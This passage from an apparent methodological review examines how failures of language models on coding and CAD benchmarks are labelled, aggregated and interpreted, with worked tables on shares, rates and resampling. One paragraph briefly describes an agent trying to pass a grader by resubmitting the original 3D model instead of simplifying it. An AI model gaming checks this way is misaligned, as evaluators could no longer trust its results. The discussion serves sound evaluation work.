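At the 35 minutes per failure that Wang and colleagues needed, 300 labels would take 175 hours per model. A team without that much time could restrict its claims to the largest categories. It could also label more of the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does by adjusting how it divides the hand labels during labelling. The sample is then no longer random, so the calculation has to account for how the team chose it.

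As with a cue's threshold, the final test needs labels that were not used to choose the labeller or write its prompt. Rechtorík and colleagues tested five set-ups on 36 cases and chose the one with the highest agreement, 90.3%. Agreement on new cases would probably be a little lower. The labeller they chose, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the two models they were evaluating, and 36 cases are too few to rule out a small bias in its own favour.

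## Does an error category show which capability is missing?

Putting an error category in a capability layer implies that the model wrote the faulty program because it lacked a particular ability. That can be false even if every label is correct, because different weaknesses can produce the same wrong program, and a model can fail at something it is able to do.

### One wrong program, several causes

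The hub from the second section is 6 mm high. When asked to make its hole twice as wide as that height, the model writes `hole(6)` instead of `hole(12)`.

| How the model could have arrived at `hole(6)` | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| It copied the hub's height and overlooked the word "twice" | Reading the instruction |
| It worked out 12, then halved it in the belief that `hole` takes a radius | Knowledge of CadQuery |
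| It made a slip, and would write `hole(12)` on most other attempts | Reliability |

BenchCAD's code for this error is F01 (wrong value), which belongs to L1, visual understanding. None of the three explanations involves vision.

The four levels that Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish help to show where the inference goes beyond the evidence:

| Level | In this example |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The model wrote `hole(6)` in this edit |
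| Error category | Wrong value |
| Hidden failure mode | A recurring pattern behind the error, such as confusing radius with diameter |
| Capability or intervention | Something that would prevent it, such as a note on what `hole` expects |

Anyone can check whether a failure occurred, but researchers choose the categories used to describe it, and nobody can directly observe the hidden failure modes behind it. Arbuzov and colleagues treat the categories as a noisy stand-in for these hidden modes and acknowledge that the size of the gap between the two has not been measured.

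Their fourth level also differs from a BenchCAD layer. A capability, in their sense, is something a developer can add to the system, such as a Python interpreter or a document lookup tool. One addition can reduce several categories of error. An interpreter, for example, helps with arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates.

In their formal model, an intervention *j* removes a fraction *r*ᵢⱼ, from 0 to 1, of the errors in category *i*. For example, a note about `hole` might remove 40% of wrong values, and a clearer instruction another 30%. BenchCAD's map assigns each code entirely to one layer, which is simpler but hides any mixture of causes.

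### Does a wrong number show poor vision?

BenchCAD assigns F01 (wrong value), F02 (wrong instance) and F03 (wrong placement) to visual understanding, although the main editing task gives the model no pictures. In their table of the abilities each task exercises, Zhang and colleagues leave visual recognition blank for this task and tick code recognition.

The best defence of the label is that L1 covers more than its name suggests. When the same hierarchy is applied to questions about code, its lowest layer is called "CadQuery code recognition", so L1 could mean forming a correct idea of the part from any available source. This reading fits F02 quite well, since a model asked to enlarge the rear hole must work out from the coordinates which hole is at the rear. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' example of F03, in which the model misreads where the origin of a face lies.

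Their experiment with added pictures of the original part offers some support. Only o3 clearly benefited, and it gained most on T5 edits, which rebuild several blocks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures helped o3 identify features that the instruction described loosely, such as "the longer end". However, GPT-5.3 with thinking lost about 20 points on T5 edits when it received the same kind of picture, so the pictures could also hurt performance.

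The defence is weakest for F01. In the cylinder example, the model only had to copy 5.85 from the instruction, which takes no understanding of the part's shape, but it wrote 5.6. It might have copied the number carelessly, made a mistake recalculating the 30% increase from the original 4.5, or rounded to a tidier size. In T3 edits, which derive one dimension from another, the model could also pick the wrong number from the program or multiply it incorrectly.

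The three codes would fit the layer better if it were called "reading the task and the program". A large L1 count in the editing task would then no longer be evidence of poor vision.

The category assigned to the motor cap failure in Case 167 is similarly doubtful. Zhang and colleagues blame a mistaken belief about how `.hole()` works, which would put the failure in L2 (CAD operations), but they assign it to L4 (spatial reasoning and code synthesis). L4 would be right if the models knew how `.hole()` works but planned the steps in the wrong order. To check, one could ask each model what happens to a hole when a later step adds material above it.

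### Two other ways to sort causes

*Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), tests agents on professional computer work, from financial filings to machining. Its failure scheme has four headings:

| Heading | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Missing domain knowledge; invented data or results |
| Approach | A wrong strategy; abandoning the task early |
| Execution | Bugs; output in the wrong format |
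| Infrastructure | Faults in the graphical interface; running out of time or computing resources |

The test for missing domain knowledge is whether a domain expert would have avoided the mistake. This test is easy to apply but too broad, because an expert would also avoid most bugs and would probably save the file in the right format. It also concerns what an expert would do, but the inference depends on what this model would do if it had the expert's knowledge.

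Sun and colleagues applied the scheme to the public tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed in the Claude Code harness. One language model read the logs of each run and wrote an analysis that cited the evidence, which GPT-4o then classified. Excluding timeouts, GPT-4o put 47% of failures under approach, 31% under understanding and 22% under execution. The execution figure includes 4% for problems with the graphical interface, which the scheme lists under infrastructure.

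Sun and colleagues' definitions do not support their conclusion that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. They reach it by adding together the approach and understanding categories, which gives 78% of the failures, but only 25% of the failures were gaps in domain knowledge. Another 30% were wrong strategies, which they define as errors that domain ignorance does not explain, and 17% were tasks that the agent abandoned early or left incomplete. A better test would be to give the agent an expert's notes on each failed task and run it again.

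*UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this guesswork by checking failures against the prompt. Six models received screenshots of 95 web applications and had to write working versions. If an application did not build or its home page did not load, the model received the error messages and had up to three attempts to fix it. After these attempts, 101 failures remained, excluding one project that a safety filter had blocked.

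Of these, 39 broke one of four explicit instructions:

| Instruction | Failures that broke it |
|---|---|
| Do not replace the supplied project files | 26 |
| Declare every additional package | 11 |
| Use relative paths when importing files | 2 |
| Keep source files in the `src` folder | 0 |

The other 62 were coding or factual errors. The largest group was 35 failures in which the program imported icons missing from the supplied version of an icon library.

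The models also failed in different ways. GLM-4.6V broke an instruction in 27 of its 45 failures. GPT-5.4 broke no instructions in its 15 failures, 10 of which involved missing icons. A file checker would therefore be more useful for GLM-4.6V, and a list of available icons for GPT-5.4.

Anyone can verify whether a program broke an instruction, but why it did so remains uncertain. GLM-4.6V declared a package called `react-calendar` and then imported `react-big-calendar`. It seems to have lost track of the name while trying to follow the instruction. In a separate analysis of smaller models, Chen and colleagues put all the kinds of failure that break an instruction under "inconsistency", together with wrong file paths. Both labels are reasonable, but "broken instruction" suggests a problem with obedience, while "inconsistency" suggests a problem with keeping track of several files.

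The missing icons are just as ambiguous. GPT-5.4 imported an icon called `Funnel`, which was named `Filter` in the supplied version of the library and renamed in later ones. The paper's label for this category, "hallucinated icon", suggests that the model made up the name, but it used the right name for the wrong version.

### Supply the ability and try again

A stronger test is to supply what the model supposedly lacks, keep everything else the same, and repeat the task. For the hub, the prompt could state that `hole` takes a diameter. If the model then writes `hole(12)`, missing knowledge of CadQuery becomes a much more likely explanation.

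The test needs a comparison, because a longer prompt or a second attempt might also change the answer. Some runs could include an equally long note on an unrelated point, such as the library's units. The aid should also mainly reduce the failures it targets. For example, a note about `hole` should reduce confusion between radius and diameter but have little effect on misplaced holes. If every kind of failure becomes rarer, the aid may have just made the tasks easier.

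Arbuzov and colleagues collect several examples of changes that reduce some kinds of error but not others. Letting a model run its calculations in Python raised its score on a set of arithmetic problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problems. In a study of debugging, feedback from running the code helped with syntax errors and undefined names but not with faulty logic.

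Some interventions remove an error whatever its cause, so their success is weak evidence about the cause. Constrained decoding, for example, prevents a model from choosing any token that would break a required format. The format errors disappear whether the model had not learned the format or had learned it but applied it inconsistently.

### A language the models barely knew

*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest tests of this kind, using Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for HarmonyOS applications. Models have seen little Cangjie code in training, so a failure could mean that they do not know the language or that they cannot solve the problem.

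The researchers translated 248 Python tasks into Cangjie by hand, 164 from HumanEval and 84 from ClassEval, a benchmark of whole classes. They tested six large models with no help, with a short syntax reference, with retrieved documentation, and with retrieved code. They also tested three of the models as agents that could read documentation and run the compiler.

The first author built the taxonomy by sorting 788 failed GPT-5 programs, covering all five methods, into six categories. A seventh category covers timeouts. Two language models then labelled the failures in the full benchmark. They reproduced nearly all of the 788 hand labels and agreed with each other almost completely (kappa of at least 0.98). The compiler messages that came with most failures no doubt helped.

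Without help, GPT-5 solved only 4.8% of the tasks from written descriptions. Across the six models, 83.9% of the 1,414 failures were "foreign syntax", such as a Python loop that the Cangjie compiler rejects. The 2,146-token syntax reference, which covers 20 topics, raised GPT-5's pass rate to 50.4%. Across all six models, it reduced failures to 944, of which 30.0% were foreign syntax.

The following counts for the six models' 1,488 attempts are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

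| Outcome | No help | Syntax reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 74 | 544 | +470 |
| Foreign syntax | 1,186 | 283 | −903 |
| Library error | 175 | 327 | +152 |
| Wrong type, or changing a fixed value | 37 | 154 | +117 |
| Duplicate definition | 0 | 84 | +84 |
| Logic error | 8 | 87 | +79 |
| Runtime exception or timeout | 6 | 9 | +3 |

Library errors, such as calling a method that Cangjie does not have, rose from 12.4% to 34.6% of failures and became the largest category. Their number also nearly doubled. Each failure was labelled by the first error observed, so foreign syntax had probably been hiding many library errors. The increase therefore does not mean that the reference made the models worse at using libraries.

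The reference removed about 900 syntax failures but added only 470 passes, so roughly half of the programs that no longer failed on syntax failed for another reason. Not knowing the syntax did cause failures, but it was often not the only cause.

Some of the new failures may be side effects of the reference. Duplicate definitions mostly occurred when a model wrote its own `main` function, which clashed with the one in the test program. The reference includes a topic on program structure, which may have encouraged models to write a `main` function.

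The retrieval methods also added Cangjie material to the prompt, but foreign syntax still made up 56.6% of failures with retrieved code and 60.9% with retrieved documentation. Seeing some Cangjie was evidently not enough to prevent these errors. The search often returned irrelevant passages, such as documentation on lists for a task about cutting up text.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the models a correct Python solution to translate. When GPT-5 had the syntax reference, adding the Python solution lowered its pass rate from 50.4% to 37.9%. It should have helped a great deal if the main difficulty had been finding an algorithm. On the HumanEval tasks, the share of GPT-5's programs that compiled fell from 67.1% to 45.1%, which suggests that the Python code led it to revert to Python syntax.

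The same aid raised GPT-5's pass rate from 66.9% to 77.0% when the model worked as an agent in the Codex harness. Unlike a model with one attempt, an agent can compile its program and remove leftover Python. So if an aid fails to help in one setting, the model may still have lacked the ability that the aid supplies.

### The same questions with pictures and with code

BenchCAD contains a similar test. Its 2,400 numerical questions come in two versions, one with pictures of a part and one with the program that builds it. A question might ask for the number of teeth on a gear or the ratio of two diameters. Counts must be exact, and ratios must be within 5% of the right answer.

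The best total score was 0.587 from pictures and 0.838 from code. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a model could do with a blank picture (0.375) or no code (0.223). The best model with pictures therefore closed about 34% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, and the best model with code closed about 79%.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro without thinking show how the difference varies by layer:

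| Questions about | Pictures | Blank picture | Code | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the part (L1) | 0.750 | 0.376 | 0.914 | 0.040 |
| CAD operations (L2) | 0.462 | 0.325 | 0.782 | 0.257 |
| Parametric abstraction (L3) | 0.536 | 0.418 | 0.867 | 0.290 |
| Spatial reasoning (L4) | 0.688 | 0.296 | 0.537 | 0.420 |
| Total | 0.587 | 0.375 | 0.836 | 0.223 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret a large gap between the picture and code versions as a sign that the model has trouble seeing the part, not reasoning about it. For L3, this is a reason not to take the layer labels literally. Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking scored 0.793 on the L3 questions from code but 0.426 on the same questions from pictures, barely above the blank score of 0.418. The picture score alone would look like a lack of parametric knowledge.

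Comparing the two versions does not quite isolate vision, because the code may, for example, state the number of teeth outright, which lets the model answer without any engineering knowledge. A third version, with the dimensions written on the pictures, would help separate seeing a feature from measuring it.

The L4 questions do not fit the pattern. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher from pictures than from code, while GPT-4o scored 0.396 from pictures and 0.688 from code. For questions about how a part is arranged in space, a picture may give some models the answer more directly than a program does.

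The blank L1 scores also differ, at 0.376 and 0.040, even though the two versions contain the same questions and equally little information once the pictures and code are removed. The input can't explain this difference, which could reflect different models or a greater willingness to guess in one version. With the pictures, o3 scored 0.327 in total, below the blank score of 0.376, so its result may also partly reflect how it answers when unsure.

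Sharper pictures, another way to give models better vision, had mixed effects when models wrote programs from pictures. Increasing the picture size from 256 to 512 pixels raised GPT-5.3's average IoU from 0.117 to 0.150 without thinking and from 0.166 to 0.180 with thinking. At 768 pixels, the scores fell to 0.142 without thinking and 0.117 with thinking.

### Right shape, wrong orientation

BenchCAD's rotation test changes the scoring instead of the input, by taking the best IoU over 24 orientations. These include the original orientation, so the score cannot fall, and even a poor match may gain a little by chance.

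Zhang and colleagues applied the test to 164 parts that GPT-4o had built from pictures:

| Plane on which the correct program starts | Parts | Average gain in IoU |
|---|---|---|
| XY (horizontal) | 70 | 0.046 |
| XZ (vertical) | 40 | 0.231 |
| YZ (vertical) | 54 | 0.214 |

The much larger gains for the vertical planes are good evidence that GPT-4o often built roughly the right shape in the wrong orientation, but they do not show why. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models tend to start on the XY plane because most CAD examples do. But they also use this kind of error as an example of poor spatial recognition, and the editing taxonomy classifies a wrong axis as a failure to understand CAD operations.

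A fourth possibility is that the mixed-up camera positions in the benchmark's original prompt misled some models about which way the part faced. Repeating the test with the corrected prompt would show how much of the gain remains. If the gain stayed large, a further test could name the starting plane in the prompt to see whether GPT-4o can use the right plane when told to.

### Cannot, or did not?

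All these tests assume that the model tried to do the task. A taxonomy can misclassify a refusal or an unfinished attempt as a missing ability, particularly if the benchmark scores all three as zero.

In *UI2App*, the provider's safety filter blocked one of GPT-5.4's projects before the model had written anything. Chen and colleagues score the project as zero in the main results, because a user would have received no application, but leave it out of the 101 classified failures. This is a sensible way to handle refusals. Excluding it from the main results too would raise GPT-5.4's build rate from 83.2% to 84.0%.

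Stopping early is harder to interpret. In *Agents' Last Exam*, an agent might stop because it cannot continue, or because it wrongly thinks it has finished. The harness can also affect how far it gets. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, so some failures in Claude Code probably do not show a limit of the model. Runs that reach the five-hour limit need a separate status, since the agent might have succeeded with more time.

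BenchCAD has a similar problem with F06 (almost no change), which it classifies as a failure to understand CAD operations. Claude Opus 4.7 often returned the program unchanged. An unchanged program contains no attempt at the edit, so it doesn't show which operations the model understands. The obvious check is to tell the model that nothing has changed and ask it to try again.

An agent may also try to pass the test without doing the work. Several tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* have checks to prevent this. In one, the agent must simplify a detailed 3D model, and the grader determines whether it has made a meaningful reduction or effectively resubmitted the original. An agent that fails this check might still be able to simplify the model properly. To find out, evaluators could run the task again and tell the agent that resubmitting the original will not count.

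Sometimes a model may fail because it does not infer what the task requires. One *UI2App* application was a musical keyboard, shown only in screenshots. Four of the six models drew keys that made no sound, one application did not build, and only Kimi K2.5 produced a working instrument. The four models did not infer from the screenshots that the keys needed sound, but they may still be able to program it. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for sound could test this.

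Repeated attempts give more direct evidence of a missing capability than an error category does. With the Cangjie syntax reference, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the HumanEval tasks in one attempt, but 96.3% in at least one of ten. So for about a third of the tasks, a single failure would have wrongly suggested that the model couldn't solve them. The model was unreliable at those tasks, which still matters to a user who has no tests to identify the correct program.

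The evidence is lopsided, because one sound success shows that a model can do a task, while repeated failure only limits how often it succeeds. If a model fails *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten failures, the limit is about 26%, and for 100 it is about 3%. Even 100 failures say little if the model refused every time or took the same shortcut, because it never made a real attempt. The conditions have to change as well:

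| Change | What a success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | The model can do the task but not reliably |
| State the requirement explicitly | It had not recognised what the task required |
| Allow more time or use another harness | The original set-up was holding it back |
| Block the shortcut and say so | It had been avoiding the work |
| Supply a missing fact | It lacked knowledge but could use it |
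| Replace pictures with code | It had trouble getting the information from the pictures |

If the model still fails after all the relevant changes, the last step is to compare its results with those on matched tasks that do not need the ability. For F01, the two versions of a task could ask for the same change to the same part, but one would state the new radius and the other would require the model to calculate it. If the model copies stated numbers correctly but often gets calculated ones wrong, evaluators would have good reason to move those failures from visual understanding to calculation.

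## What goes wrong when failures are added up by layer?

Once every failure has a label, evaluators usually add up the labels in each capability layer and compare the totals across models. The result depends heavily on whether they divide each total by the number of failures the model had, which gives the layer's share, or by the number of tasks it attempted, which gives the layer's rate. A model's share for a layer can rise while its rate falls.

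BenchCAD's main conclusion about its editing failures is that they shift between layers depending on the model. Older and smaller models fail mostly in L2 (CAD operations), while the failures left in recent large models without thinking are mostly in L1 (visual understanding). Thinking models do better on both layers but reach what the paper calls a "ceiling" in L3 (parametric abstraction) and L4 (spatial reasoning and code synthesis). Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking moves a model's ability up the layers instead of reducing every kind of error equally.

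They illustrate this with a pie chart for each of the ten runs. Each pie leaves out execution failures and shows each of the four layers' share of the rest. The number above it gives these remaining failures as a percentage of all edits.

### A larger share and a lower rate

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks, and neither has any execution failures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
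| L1 failures | 10 | 3 |
| L2 failures | 20 | 1 |
| L3–L4 failures | 10 | 8 |
| All failures | 40 | 12 |
| L3–L4 share | 25% | 67% |
| L3–L4 rate | 10% | 8% |

Model B fails fewer tasks than model A at L3 and L4, but a pie chart makes model B's problem with those layers look much bigger.

The shares are still informative. From model A to model B, L1 failures fell by 70%, L2 failures by 95% and L3–L4 failures by only 20%. The shares would have stayed the same if every kind of failure had fallen by the same proportion, so a change in them can support the claim that thinking does not reduce all errors equally. Model B's developers can also use its shares to see where most of the remaining failures are.

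The claim of a ceiling implies that the rate of L3–L4 failures stays about the same while other failures become rarer. Here the rates are 10% and 8%, and on 100 tasks a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with both a ceiling and a real improvement that the test was too small to detect.

Readers can recover a rate from one of BenchCAD's pies by multiplying the slice by the number above it, as in 67% × 12% = 8%. The paper's bar chart of each model's 748 outcomes shows the rates directly, so it is better evidence for a ceiling than the pies. It would be most useful to compare results with and without thinking for the three models that Zhang and colleagues ran both ways, since comparing different models mixes the effect of thinking with the models' other differences. A table of counts would make this easy, but the paper gives the values only in the charts.

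*Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) reports that the failures of stronger code models tend to include proportionally fewer compilation errors and more runtime errors and wrong answers. The proportions could shift this way even if runtime errors and wrong answers were also becoming rarer.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on backend software, concludes that the "frontier of failure" moves from low-level implementation to reasoning as models improve. It bases the move to reasoning on the prominence of logic errors within the failures of GPT-5 (30 cases) and Qwen3-Coder-480B (49 cases). Its evidence that low-level errors become less common is firmer, because it compares counts across models. The small Qwen3-8B had 76 errors from missing file paths, and GPT-5 had 19.

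### Layers with more categories

BenchCAD assigns three codes each to L1 and L2 but only one each to L3 and L4. A labeller who chose codes at random would put 75% of the failures in L1 and L2. Careless or uncertain labelling therefore moves every model's shares towards that split.

Suppose a labeller guesses in this way for 20% of failures and gets the rest right. Model A's L3–L4 share stays at 25%, because guessing also gives 25%. Model B's falls to 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 25% = 58%. The gap between the models shrinks from 42 points to 33, although the models have not changed.

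The corrections for labelling errors described earlier can deal with this, but they can't add a category the taxonomy lacks. For example, a wrong calculation in a T3 edit could well count as a failure of parametric abstraction, but the only L3 code is for incomplete updates, so the failure goes under "wrong value" in L1.

Comparing the same layer across models is therefore safer than comparing different layers within one model. A claim such as "this model fails three times as often in L1 as in L3" depends partly on how many failure modes the taxonomy lists for each layer.

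### When a category belongs to one type of task

F08 is the only L4 code, and its cue requires a T5-style edit, which rebuilds several blocks. T5 makes up 154 of the 748 edits, or 20.6%. A team that followed the cue strictly could never find an L4 rate above 20.6%, however bad the model was at spatial reasoning. The motor cap in Case 167 suggests that the labellers made exceptions.

The number of T5 edits also affects the L4 share. Suppose a model fails 40% of T5 edits, always with F08, and 10% of all other edits, always with a code from a lower layer. The table shows how the L4 share changes if the benchmark's designers halve or double the number of T5 edits without changing the number of other edits.

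| T5 edits | Other edits | L4 failures | Other failures | L4 share | L4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 594 | 31 | 59 | 34% | 5% |
| 154 | 594 | 62 | 59 | 51% | 8% |
| 308 | 594 | 123 | 59 | 67% | 14% |

The model is the same in every row. Using rates instead of shares does not solve the problem, because the L4 rate nearly triples too. Only the failure rate within T5 stays constant, at 40%.

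This matters for BenchCAD's claim because the models have nearly solved edits that replace a single number. Most of the remaining failures will be on harder types of edit, and if the type of edit largely determines which layer a failure is assigned to, a rising L4 share may show little more than that T5 edits are hard. A table of layer rates for each type of edit would help to check this. If thinking models also had a larger L4 share within T5, the difficulty of T5 edits alone could not explain the shift.

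### Faults behind a crash

Crashes can hide later faults, so models that crash often can appear to have few failures in the later layers. Syntax errors probably hid later faults in this way in Cheng and colleagues' Cangjie study.

The usual remedy is a conditional rate, which divides the failures at a stage by the number of programs that reached it. This needs care because the programs that reach a stage may come from easier tasks. Suppose models C and D each attempt 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones.

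| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks: programs that ran | 40 | 50 |
| Easy tasks: wrong shape | 4 | 5 |
| Hard tasks: programs that ran | 10 | 40 |
| Hard tasks: wrong shape | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong shapes per 100 tasks | 9 | 25 |
| Wrong shapes among programs that ran | 18% | 28% |
| The same, weighted half easy and half hard | 30% | 30% |

Model D builds almost three times as many wrong shapes, and even the conditional rate makes it look worse. But each model gets 10% of shapes wrong on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. Model D's rate is higher only because more of its programs ran on the hard tasks. Weighting the two kinds of task equally for both models removes the difference:

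0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%.

In general, the team calculates the conditional rate for each type of task and averages these rates with the same weights for every model. This still assumes that crashed programs would have been no worse than other programs for the same type of task. Without that assumption, model C could have anywhere from 9 to 59 wrong shapes, since any of its 50 crashed programs might also have had one.

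*Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which asks models to build complete web applications, classifies behavioural failures only in applications that start. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes 14.0% of the applications by the five weakest models and none by the top models. The weakest models' behavioural failures therefore come from a selected group of applications. The paper also breaks down failures by model. Missing features account for 58.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, a larger share than for other models, but this does not show that Gemini omits features more often than they do.

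### Crashes that fail every check

Some evaluators do the opposite and count a crashed program as failing every check. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge they did this in earlier drafts of their study of CAD agents. Of the 151 failed attempts in their main results, 95 never produced a valid solid, and the other 56 produced one that did not meet the specification.

They also tested a third set-up, in which the same model acted in turn as planner, coder and checker. The counts for the single-attempt column are approximate because they come from several published percentages.

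| Outcome of 156 attempts | One attempt, no feedback | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|
| Met the specification | 100 | 96 |
| Valid solid, but wrong | 22 | 7 |
| No valid solid | 34 | 53 |

If failures to build a solid counted as wrong dimensions, the failure rate for dimensions would be 36% with one attempt and 38% with the three roles. Among valid solids, the rates are about 18% and 7%. Combining the two kinds of failure hides that the three-role set-up produced a valid solid less often but got the dimensions wrong far less often.

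Conditional scores can also mislead if nobody reports how many programs reached the stage being scored. In BenchCAD's task of writing a program from pictures, o3 has an average IoU of 0.50, compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking. But only 5.6% of o3's programs ran, so its average must exclude the ones that crashed. If every crash counted as zero, o3 would score about 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.26.

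### Two denominators in IChart2Code

*ICHART2CODE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports failures in both ways. Its benchmark gives a model a screenshot of an interactive chart, the chart's data and a description of how the chart should respond to actions such as clicking. The model has to write a working web page. Four models attempted 377 tasks each, and 1,220 of the 1,508 resulting pages passed the basic tests for loading and displaying a chart.

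The failure analysis uses all 1,508 pages for these basic tests, which gives a failure rate of 19.1%. For the other three dimensions, it uses only the 1,220 pages that ran. The main leaderboard instead assigns a score of zero on every dimension to any page that did not run. The last column below comes from averaging the four models' leaderboard scores.

| Dimension | Failure rate among pages that ran | Failure rate with crashes as zero |
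|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the data | 25.8% | 40.0% |
| Initial appearance | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| Response to interactions | 27.8% | 41.6% |

A user who wants a correct chart needs the last column, because a page that does not load is no help. A developer who wants to know how well models reproduce data needs the middle column.

Whether crashes count as zero has a large effect on comparisons between models. When they do, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leads Qwen3-VL-8B by 41 points on fidelity to the data. Among pages that ran, its lead is about 19 points, so more than half of the apparent difference in handling data comes from pages that did not run.

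The three percentages in the middle column are average shares of failed checks, although according to the paper, a page counts as failing a dimension if it fails at least one check. Dividing the leaderboard scores by the share of pages that ran reproduces all three percentages. A page that fails one of its 12 appearance checks therefore adds only one twelfth of a failure, so the percentage of pages with at least one visible mistake is probably well above 41.3%.

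### One hard task, many failures

In a chart of failures by layer, the three identical motor caps in Case 167 count as three L4 failures, but they all depend on one instruction and one original program. If the instruction is unclear, all three labels are doubtful.

This can affect much of a strong model's failure profile. In *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026), all the models produced identical partial solutions to two C# tasks. Gemini, the most accurate, failed only twice in the whole benchmark, presumably on those two tasks. Testing more models would add failures but little evidence about which kinds of task cause them.

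Suppose ten models each attempt the same 100 tasks and produce 30 L4 failures in 1,000 attempts, a rate of 3%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2.1% to 4.3%. But if all 30 failures came from three tasks that every model failed, the team has seen only three difficult tasks in 100, and the interval is about 1% to 8.5%.

Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole tasks, a method called a cluster bootstrap:

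1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, include every attempt by every model.
3. Calculate the layer rates and the differences between models.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

Using the same draw for all models keeps the comparison paired. A draw with many hard tasks affects both models being compared, so much of that effect cancels out in the difference between their results.

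*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) applies this method to 15 tasks with five repetitions each. Intervals that treat every attempt as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower. In Rodrigues and colleagues' study, 19 of the 31 silent failures came from two of the 13 tasks, and the interval for the rate without feedback widens from 9.5–20.4% to 5.8–24.4%. Rodrigues and colleagues also repeated the comparison without the ambiguous L-shaped bracket. The rates were 11.1% without feedback and 1.4% with it, so the bracket task did not create the difference.

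Tasks can also be related. If 20 edits start from the same program, the team should resample programs rather than individual edits. This leaves fewer units to resample, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that a cluster bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are few clusters.

The choice of unit can change a leaderboard considerably. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares methods on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. The leading tier contains 13 models when tasks are resampled individually but only 4 when whole repositories are resampled. The paper treats the smaller tier as a stress test rather than a more precise result because there are only 12 repositories.

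### 3DCodeEdit's shift towards geometry

*3DCodeEdit* makes a claim much like BenchCAD's, but publishes enough detail to recalculate the result. Models edit programs for Blender, a 3D graphics application, and the edits range from changing one dimension to redesigning a whole object. The failure analysis covers 312 tasks, based on 13 original programs, and 76 model configurations. Of these configurations, 44 are models at their standard settings, and the other 32 are runs of nine of those models at other levels of reasoning effort.

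Each failure belongs to the first stage at which the edit went wrong:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Understanding the instruction | The model omits a requested change |
| Understanding the program | It edits code that does not produce the named part |
| Writing working code | It calls a Blender function that does not exist |
| Geometric foresight | A new part collides with an existing one |
| Visibility | The change is present but too thin to see |

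Fixed rules classified the programs that did not run, using their error logs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the models under evaluation, classified the others from the instruction, the checklist, both programs and pictures of the object before and after the edit. One of the researchers separately labelled 150 of these failures, with an agreement of kappa = 0.71. Failures that could not be traced to a stage were left out.

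*3DCodeEdit* groups the configurations by the percentage of tasks they passed. The first three stages account for 82% of failures in the weakest group and under 60% in the two strongest, while geometric foresight's share rises from 18% to about 40%. The paper concludes that failures shift towards geometric foresight as models improve.

The last three columns below convert these shares into rates, using each group's average pass rate. The rates are approximate because they combine averages.

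| Tasks passed | Configurations | Geometric share of failures | Early failures per 100 tasks | Geometric failures per 100 tasks | Geometric failures among edits past the early stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 19 | 18% | 72 | 16 | 55% |
| 20–40% | 19 | 37% | 44 | 26 | 45% |
| 40–55% | 23 | 42% | 29 | 22 | 31% |
| 55% or more | 15 | 39% | 19 | 13 | 16% |

Geometric mistakes do make up a larger share of strong models' failures, but strong models don't make more of them. The rate rises from 16 per 100 tasks in the first group to 26 in the second, then falls to 13.

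The early rise is probably due to masking. The weakest models get past the first three stages in only about 28 of 100 tasks, so they have few chances to fail at geometry. When they get that far, they fail 55% of the time, compared with 16% for the strongest group. The real improvement may be larger, because the weakest models probably get that far mostly on the easier edits.

Nearly all the shift in shares also happens between the first two groups. From the second group to the fourth, early failures fall by 56% and geometric failures by about half, so the shares barely change. Models that pass at least a fifth of the tasks show little sign of a steady shift towards geometric failures.

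Models with the same pass rate can also fail in different ways. GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 67.6% of tasks, but geometry accounts for 18% of GPT-6-astra's failures (about 6 per 100 tasks) and 50% of Claude Opus 5.5's (about 16 per 100 tasks). The configuration with the highest pass rate, GPT-6.1-sol at its second-highest effort level, failed most often at understanding the program (45% of its failures) and less often at geometry (21%). A model's developer may therefore affect how it fails as much as its overall ability does.

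The 15 configurations in the strongest group are only six models run at various effort levels, so they provide less evidence than 15 different models would. All 76 configurations share the same 13 original programs. Computing a confidence interval for the shift would require resampling those programs, and with only 13 the interval could still be too narrow.

The paper has other evidence that foresight matters. In one experiment, a separate model compared pictures of the edited object with the request and described the differences to the editor. This feedback raised GPT-6.1-sol's pass rate from 64.7% to 85.6%. More reasoning effort without feedback raised it to 74.7% at most, and letting the model reread its own code raised it to 71.5%. Such feedback can also catch a forgotten instruction or an edit to the wrong part, so the gain does not measure geometric foresight alone. Classifying the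 repaired failures by stage would show how much of the gain came from geometry.

### Moving the doubtful categories

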